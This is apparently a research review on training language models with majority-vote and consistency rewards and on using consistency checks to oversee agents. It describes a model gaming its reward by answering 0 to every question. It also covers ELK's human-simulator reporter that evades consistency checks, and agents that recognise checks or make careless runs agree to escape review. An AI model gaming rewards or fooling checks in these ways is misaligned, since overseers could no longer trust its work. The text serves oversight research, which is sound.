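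The gap between TTRL and GRPO with true rewards almost disappears when the training questions are separate from the test. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a separate collection and tested them on MATH-500. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 63.6% to 67.8%, while GRPO raised it to 67.4%. For Llama 3.2 3B, TTRL raised accuracy from 47.0% to 51.0%, while GRPO raised it to 51.8%.

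Wilson and colleagues point to earlier research in which Qwen models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. A gain after training on majority-vote labels therefore does not prove that the model learned anything about the right answers from those labels.

Agreement can also keep rising when accuracy doesn't. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the share of runs that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with true ones and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The trained model scored only 22% on this test, so most of the answers its runs agreed on were wrong.

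### Collapse

Longer training can erase the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues reported an early case in which training with a majority-vote reward first improved the model's performance and later made it collapse.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions in mathematics or science, using the most common of 16 answers to each question as the label. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose earlier training had included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, kept its gains. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

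By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was giving the same final answer, 0, to unrelated science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated in its reasoning that this required 68.4 grams of sugar, but it answered 0. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction, it reached the right formula in its reasoning and again answered 0. Every run of these questions ended in 0, so every run earned the full reward.

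The proposition doesn't explain this outcome, since 0 is unlikely to have been the model's leading answer to most science questions at the start. Shared parameters probably explain it, because one change that makes every final answer 0 produces perfect agreement on all the questions at once, whereas learning to agree on each question separately takes many changes. Zhang and colleagues had already mentioned answering 0 to every mathematics problem as a way to exploit a majority-vote reward.

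Resampling the final answers would not have revealed the problem. Reading the reasoning next to the answer would have revealed it immediately. A negation check would have too, because both answers would have been 0 when they should add up to 80 contracts.

### How wrong labels can still produce good updates

TTRL does much better than it would if wrong labels simply taught wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues explain its success by looking at whole batches of questions. Each update combines the effects of hundreds of questions, and they estimate that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The result depends more on whether the errors from many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

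An update is a long list of small changes, one for each parameter. Two updates can be compared by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers from a model and calculated the updates that voted labels and true labels would each have produced.

Updates from true labels are only partly alike if they come from different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between true-label updates from two halves of the questions was 0.606. When one half used voted labels instead, the cosine was 0.600. After correction for the noise from using a limited number of questions, the cosine between the voted and true directions was 0.999. Four other Qwen and Llama models gave similar results.

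The explanation lies in how errors add up. If B questions each contribute a change of typical length s, and ρ is the average cosine between those changes, then

(length of the total)² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

For true labels on questions where the majority was right, ρ was about 0.022. This is small, but it matters when there are many questions. For the errors caused by voting, ρ was below 0.0005, about the same as for random rewards.

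Suppose a batch has 256 questions, 76 of them with wrong labels, and every contribution and every error has length 1. With ρ at 0.022, the true contributions have a sum of length about 41. The sum of the 76 errors has length about 9 if they are unrelated and 76 if they all point the same way.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, voting picked the wrong answer to 76 of the 256 questions. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made the right answer more probable on 82% of those 76, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong labels.

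Wilson and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number by corrupting true rewards in two ways. They flipped some at random and others by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true direction for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

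| Share of rewards that were wrong | Flipped at random | Flipped by the rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The update still pointed in the right direction when nearly a third of the rewards were wrong at random, but it pointed slightly away from that direction when the errors were equally frequent and followed a common rule.

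The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with voted labels and once with true ones. On MATH-500, voted labels raised the accuracy of a single run by 23.7 points and true labels raised it by 26.2 points. But voted labels raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 runs only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. Training on voted labels therefore produced about 90% of the gain from true labels in single answers, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. It mostly made the model give its existing leading answer more often.

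Training on majority-vote labels corrected some wrong majority answers on problems the model had not trained on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling would correct by chance.

Agreement became a worse guide to accuracy as training went on. On the training questions, the share of runs that matched the majority exceeded the share that were correct by 9 percentage points at the start and by 15 at the end. When training used true labels instead, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points.

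The comparison of updates may make voting look somewhat better than it is. It used only 164 of the 256 questions, because on the other 92 the true reward gave all 16 answers the same score and so gave no update direction to compare. If all 16 answers are wrong, a majority-vote reward can still favour the most common mistake, and the comparison leaves out that effect.

Rahman and colleagues provide independent evidence that some models tolerate wrong labels. They replaced the true answers to a share of the training questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests the model was memorising the labels.

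Repeated questions may explain why Rahman and colleagues' experiments ended in collapse and Wilson and colleagues' didn't. Wilson and colleagues drew at most 5,120 questions from a collection of about 29,000, so few can have come up twice. At Rahman and colleagues' usual batch size of 64, Qwen2.5-3B would have seen each of its 1,024 questions about 50 times by step 846. Wilson and colleagues expect voted labels to fail when a model trains on the same questions until errors in the labels accumulate. Over the nine steps they examined closely, these errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. But the experiments also used different models and subjects, so repetition is not the only possible cause.

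### Close races between answers

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how a model's answers to individual questions change as it trains on them repeatedly. They count a question as locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer ever overtook the leading one.

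When two answers start out about equally likely, a few votes can decide which one wins. Suppose eight runs split four, three and one among answers A, B and C. A becomes the label, and half of the runs match it, so in the simplest version of the algorithm the push on A is 4/8 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.25. The push on B is 3/8 × (−1/2) = −0.19, and the push on C is −0.06. If one run had chosen B instead of A, the pushes on A and B would have been swapped. The update makes the winning answer more probable, so it is more likely to win the next vote too.

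For two leading answers and a small step size η, Hwang and colleagues derive the probability that the runner-up wins. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable number, it is

P(runner-up wins) = 1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

Here the gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' starting probabilities, σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. A wider gap helps the leader, and a larger step size helps the runner-up because it gives each chance vote more weight. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time, and the last change of lead usually came long before the question locked in.

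In a real model, answers share parameters. As training lowers the probability of trailing answers, it can also lower the probability of whichever leading answer is more closely tied to them in the parameters. The runner-up can then win even without lucky votes. Hwang and colleagues simulated this effect from measurements taken before training and tested the predictions with three models on multiple-choice questions. The simulation predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The simulation also worked when the models trained on up to 64 questions together. Each answer in these experiments was a single token from a fixed list, so the formula may not apply to models that write out long reasoning or take actions.

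If two answers are almost equally common before training and chance decides which one the model learns, training the same model again may produce the other. If the initially less common answer has a 30% chance of being learned, two separately trained copies would end up with different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), although each copy would give the same answer almost every time it was asked. An overseer could therefore find some locked-in errors by comparing separately trained copies. This would require a second training run, and it wouldn't help when the wrong answer is much more common from the start.

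### Testing the proposed remedies

Stopping early is the easiest remedy and would have prevented the collapse of Qwen2.5-3B. But a developer without an answer key has to guess when to stop, because the training reward can keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. Stopping before the collapse also doesn't prevent lock-in, since the winner among closely matched answers is usually clear well before the question locks in.

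Yang and colleagues tried to slow premature agreement. Their method gives a question less weight in the update if the runs produce very few distinct answers (at most three among 32 runs, for example). It also uses the model's confidence, estimated from its token probabilities, to choose the label. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.8% on the three mathematics tests, about two points more than with ordinary TTRL.

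That gain is small, and part of it may come from the new way of choosing labels. The penalty also slows learning on a question whether the model's answers have settled on a wrong answer or the right one. A model could avoid the penalty by giving the same wrong answer in 28 runs and four different answers in the other four.

Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning that leads to an answer instead of the number of votes for it. After each step of a run's reasoning, their method, CoVo, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the final answers that its runs produced. A run scores well if its own final answer is the most probable one after most steps, and if other answers stop being the most probable early in the run. On MMLU, the run's own final answer was the most probable after an average of 82% of the steps in correct responses, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. A second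 reward encourages the model to explore less probable lines of reasoning.

During training, this reward identified correct answers more reliably than voting did. The final accuracy on MATH-500 was almost the same:

| Model | TTRL | CoVo | GRPO with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

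On a 500-problem test, a difference of 0.2 points is one problem. CoVo may still be safer in long training, where voting is more likely to collapse, but these results come from a single pass through the training questions. CoVo's reward can also be exploited, because a run that settles on an answer before its first step and never changes it would get the highest possible score for consistency. An agent that judges a contract by its title could earn that score.

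Llama 3.2 3B had failed to improve substantially with a majority-vote reward. It improved with the same reward after Rahman and colleagues first trained it to imitate 43,500 written solutions to mathematics problems, including the full reasoning. When they left the reasoning out of the solutions, the reward again produced no substantial gains. They got the best results by training the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the solutions.

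This was the only remedy that turned failure into success, but it relied on an answer key. The researchers kept only solutions whose final answers were correct and trained the model on them before voting began. A developer may have no such solutions for tasks that nobody can check. The researchers tested the remedy only on mathematics, with one small model.

Wilson and colleagues recommend training on varied questions the model has not seen before, with labels from the current version of the model. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the true update. Larger batches don't seem to be enough. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with true labels after ten steps, although the difference was within the margin of error.

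Subtracting chance agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do when paying people, would remove the reward for answering 0 to everything. The correction would not help with the 30 hard questions in the worked example, because the model could settle on a different wrong answer for each one.

### From wrong answers to careless work

All these experiments scored final answers to questions with known solutions, mostly in mathematics and science. The models had no contracts to read or tools to use, and nobody recorded whether a run had taken the steps its task required. The results therefore show that majority-vote training can make wrong answers consistent, but not how often it would make an agent careless.

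The zeros come closest to showing carelessness, because a model that calculates 68.4 grams and answers 0 has not based its answer on its own work. Rahman and colleagues also had another model judge whether each run's reasoning supported its answer. In a separate experiment with true rewards and only eight training questions, many of Llama's correct mathematics answers came with reasoning that did not support them, which could not have been found by checking the answers against a key alone.

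Part of the explanation for these results should also apply to agents. A majority-vote reward depends only on which answer is most common, so it will favour a shortcut that most runs share, much as payments for matching answers do in a low-effort equilibrium. It could also reinforce care if the agent already reads the contracts in most runs.

A model can still learn well from wrong majority votes if the errors are specific to each question and so cancel out. This finding is less reassuring for shortcuts than for ordinary mistakes. A model that judges contracts by their titles applies one rule to every contract, so its errors are more likely to push training in the same direction, as the errors from the length rule did. The researchers imposed that rule artificially, so the size of the effect for a real shortcut is unknown.

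A developer could check whether majority-vote training strengthens a shortcut by running the test with planted clauses before and after the training. It would have done so if the agents agreed more often afterward but opened fewer files and found fewer of the planted clauses.

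## Training on paraphrase and logical consistency

Qwen2.5-3B earned a full majority-vote reward by answering 0 to unrelated questions, but those answers would have failed a negation check. A developer might therefore reward a model only when its answers are consistent across rewordings, opposite questions and parts of the task. Careful work might then become the only practical way to earn the reward.

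### Consistent answers about what a human would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined a version of this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Their problem concerns honesty rather than care, but it also involves answers that nobody can check directly. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer.

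Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has calculated about the diamond into plain language. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so skilfully that nobody could tell, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

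One proposed remedy is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations and penalise inconsistencies. For example, a human simulator might report tampering in one situation but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is better hidden. If developers chose the situations at random, a dishonest reporter would have to prepare for a huge number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might take less computation.

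Christiano and colleagues then describe a reporter that could defeat the penalty. It starts with what a human would believe, identifies the suspicious patterns that the checks would reveal, and adjusts its answers to remove them. This requires information about where human expectations are wrong. The reporter might get this from a world model only twice as large as the human's, while the predictor's could be a trillion times larger. Cheating would then take less computation than translating honestly.

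The researchers suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give honesty a large advantage. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) have since formally defined the problem as training an agent to report its beliefs about things the human can't observe.

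An agent could treat the 80 contracts the same way. If it reports which contracts a lawyer who had seen only the titles would expect to renew automatically, it can answer reworded and opposite questions without contradicting itself, because those expectations are consistent too.

### Searching for truth with a consistency rule

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use consistency to find knowledge in real models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, estimates the probability that each text is true. CCS isn't given the right answers and doesn't change the model.

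If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, CCS adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The left term checks negation and equals zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 50% to every text. The right term prevents that because it is small only if at least one probability is close to 0. Without the left term, however, a probe could minimize the right one by assigning both texts a probability of 0.

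Suppose contract 52 has the title "Subscription agreement" but does not renew automatically. Four probes would score as follows on the two statements about it:

| Probe | "It renews" | "It does not renew" | Negation term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the title | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
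| Calls everything false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe that follows the title is wrong, but its loss is as low as the truthful probe's. Its loss would also be zero on all 80 contracts, since each title either contains the word "subscription" or doesn't.

CCS nevertheless worked fairly well in the original experiments. Across ten collections of questions and five models, it averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which direction of the probe means "true", so the researchers reported whichever was more accurate.

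### What the rule finds when something else stands out

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the contract example generalizes. For any feature that sorts questions into two groups, a probe can achieve zero loss by setting p₊ to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and p₋ to the opposite. In a second theorem, they showed that even a probe with imperfect scores can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss, as long as the loss treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically. The change replaces both probabilities with one minus their value wherever the answer needs to flip.

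The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a formula as simple as the one in CCS can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

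In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. A different prompt never stated her opinion of the text in question but explained that she always gave wrong answers about companies. With that prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give about companies, while doing relatively well on other topics.

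These results don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice when the prompt states her opinion. They also found that CCS often made the same predictions as a standard statistical method that finds the largest differences in the activations and ignores consistency. The negation rule may therefore have contributed little to the original success.

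More logical relations would rule out a feature like "Banana" or "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would identify the model's own knowledge. Other people's beliefs can also be logically consistent, and representing many people's beliefs would help a model predict internet text. Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many such features for this to work, including the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

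Later studies improved the search without settling this dispute. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by normalising groups of similar activations separately, but acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives more reason to think the knowledge is there to find. Simple probes on the middle layers of models trained to make systematic errors usually still revealed what the models knew. That doesn't mean a consistency rule alone can identify the right probe.

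### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combined logical consistency with a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. Its score is

score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

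The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

The search usually begins with eight examples labelled at random. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the new labels if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps them anyway, but less often as the search goes on. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

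Wen and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with that of CCS and of training on labels from outside the model:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) |

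They also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model, trained to rate responses, produced the scores.

Logical consistency seems to have played a supporting role, and Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mainly to predictability. Without logical consistency, ICM became more likely to give every example the same label, which happened almost every time on the task about helpfulness but rarely on the one about misconceptions. Logical consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one of their human comparisons, five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for ICM.

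The method fails when the idea the developer has in mind doesn't stand out to the model. The researchers invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then had ICM label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance because the model's notion of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The researchers also say that people must still check whether the model has understood an instruction as intended. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, showing that such methods succeed when the original model's expectations already closely approximate the process that produced the data.

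For the contracts, predictability could favour labels that follow the titles. Suppose the model can predict each label with 99% probability when all the labels follow the titles, but with only 90% when they follow the clauses, because some clauses are ambiguous. The predictability sum over 80 contracts is about −0.8 for the title labels (80 × log 0.99) and −8.4 for the clause labels (80 × log 0.9). Neither set contains a contradiction, so the title labels score higher. The percentages are invented, and a model that represents automatic renewal well might predict the clause labels better. In either case, the score depends on how well the model can predict the labels, regardless of whether anyone has read the contracts.

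### Training a model to ignore changes in the prompt

Labels are not necessary for consistency training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught models to respond to an altered prompt as they had responded to a clean one. Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model first answers a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options. The developer then adds a sentence in which the user favours the wrong option and trains the model to repeat its original answer. If y is that answer, the training minimises

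loss = −log P(y, given the altered prompt)

as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out, summed over all the altered prompts.

BCT made models better at resisting wrong suggestions without lowering their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. It also worked against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included attacks the model had not seen in training. But the model also became substantially less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful.

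The formula does not depend on whether y is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings. It gets 70 right in both, 10 right only in the clean wording, 6 right only in the altered one, and 14 wrong in both. If training makes every altered-wording answer match the clean one, the model gains the 10 and loses the 6, raising its accuracy on the altered wording from 76% to 80%. Before training, a paraphrase check could miss at most the 14 questions on which both answers were wrong. Afterwards it misses all 20 errors, because every pair of answers agrees.

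Irpan and colleagues recognise that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. In the jailbreak experiments, they kept only requests that the model had refused in their clean form, so it was trained to repeat only good answers. Refusals are easy to recognise, but a developer who can't tell whether a list of contracts is right has no equivalent filter. Suppose the clean request leads an agent to search only for "renew". BCT would teach it to return the same incomplete list when an overseer asks which contracts are extended unless a party gives notice, so the rewording would no longer expose the narrow search.

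*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse. Irpan and colleagues suggest that training a model to ignore irrelevant text may also make it less careful, because it may learn to ignore too much. They caution that their tests might have missed some loss of attention to detail. An agent reading contracts, for example, might overlook an amendment on the last page.

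### Three ways to pass

An agent can pass a consistency check by doing the work, by using the same shortcut each time, or by recognising the check and working out an answer that fits. For the contracts, these approaches would usually have the following results:

| How the agent answers | Reworded request | Opposite question | Notice periods, compared with single-contract runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the contracts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
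| Judges each contract by its title | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless all runs guess the same periods |
| Recognises the check | Passes if it can see or predict the other answer | Passes if it can see or predict the other answer | Passes only if it can see or predict every period |

A reward for passing the first two checks is the same for all three approaches. Checking the notice periods as well strengthens the incentive to read the contracts, but two careless runs might still agree by answering "30 days" for every contract.

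Doing the two counts in separate runs stops an agent from getting the second by subtracting the first from 80, but a capable model that recognises the check may still predict another copy's answer. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues' dishonest reporter does. The reporter's strategy isn't specific to one check, because it depends on which inconsistencies a human could notice.

A test designed to reveal the cheating may also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a response to proposed solutions, discusses tests based on predicting human answers, a task that a human simulator should make easier. But a human simulator could exist in a scrambled form that doesn't help with this task, and developers couldn't then distinguish it from a direct translator.

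Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent than about any other approach they discuss. They didn't have a precise definition of a reason or a working method. An overseer of an agent can at least start with the log of tool calls. If five lists match and the logs show that no run opened a file, the contracts can't be why the lists match.

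### Checks kept out of training

A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only for evaluation. If training on paraphrases raises the pass rate on paraphrase checks from 60% to 95%, but the rate on a held-out check of total fees stays at 60%, the model has probably learned something specific to paraphrases. If both rates rise, the model may be working more carefully, or it may have found a shortcut that passes both.

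Training a model to be consistent in one way can also make it more consistent on related checks. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) describes a training method called LoGIST and applies it to Llama 3.1 8B using only statements of the form "if A, then B". It then measures how often the model's answer changed when a problem was rewritten in an equivalent form absent from training, for example by changing "not both A and B" to "not A or not B". Averaged over four kinds of rewriting, the answer changed 35.6% of the time after ordinary training with GRPO and 19.8% with LoGIST. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the rates were 31.0% and 15.3%.

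The training did transfer to new forms, but they were similar to the old ones, and the rate measures only whether two answers match. The problems also included no files, so the experiment can't show whether the training would make an agent read more of them.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tests something closer to a decomposition check. A judge model gives a verdict on a scenario under each of several rules and another under the whole set, and training with GRPO rewards it when these verdicts are consistent. Training reduced contradictions on held-out scenarios, but Qwen3-8B also began to answer "yes" to almost every question about a whole set of rules. Gemma 4 31B did not. Qwen's verdicts on individual rules still varied, but it may have learned that answering "yes" about the whole set usually avoids a contradiction, which would take less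 work than applying the rules. The held-out scenarios could not rule this out because they tested the same relation that training rewarded.

A held-out check should therefore test a different relation, preferably one that requires different evidence. Rewording alone may be too easy a test. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. Its consistency was 26.3 percentage points lower on the hardest logical rewriting than on a change from active to passive voice. For o4-mini, the gap was 1.7 points.

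*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the ten forecasting checks by Paleka and colleagues to evaluate a version of Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning. The profit available from its contradictions fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but consistency on negation got worse, which a developer looking only at the overall figure would have missed.

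A check is no longer fully held out once developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a long-run pass rate of 60% on a held-out check. If they test every version on 100 jobs, the best will score about 69% by luck, so choosing it doesn't make the work more careful. If the versions do differ, repeated selection can favour shortcuts that happen to pass the check.

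Overseers can avoid this problem for a while by inventing new relations to check after training. Suppose an overseer waits until the agent has delivered its list, then asks for the total fees of contracts signed in March. Earlier rewards can't have taught the model to pass that particular check, and a fixed shortcut is likely to fail unless it also produces the fees. But a model that works out in general what an overseer might compare could still answer a new question consistently, and each check stops being new once its results are used in training.

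### Using checks to choose work for review

An overseer can also leave consistency out of the reward and use it to decide which jobs a person should examine. In the earlier example of 100 jobs, the runs disagreed on 19, of which 12 were careless. Reviewing those 19 would find 12 of the 30 careless jobs, whereas reviewing 19 chosen at random would find about six. The other 18 careless jobs passed the check, so the overseer also needs to spot-check some of the 81 jobs whose runs agreed. Reviewing ten of them would find about two more careless jobs.

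Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar use for disagreement. They would train several different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They warn that this would stop working if developers trained the reporters to raise alarms or to differ for the sake of it.

Selecting work for review can also accidentally reward agreement. Suppose the developer penalises the model in training whenever a reviewer finds careless work. A careless job is always reviewed if its runs disagree, but has only a 12% chance of review (10 out of 81) if they agree. The model can then avoid most penalties by making its careless runs agree. To prevent this, the developer could use reviews of disagreements only to correct the work, and train the model only on reviews of jobs chosen at random from the full 100.
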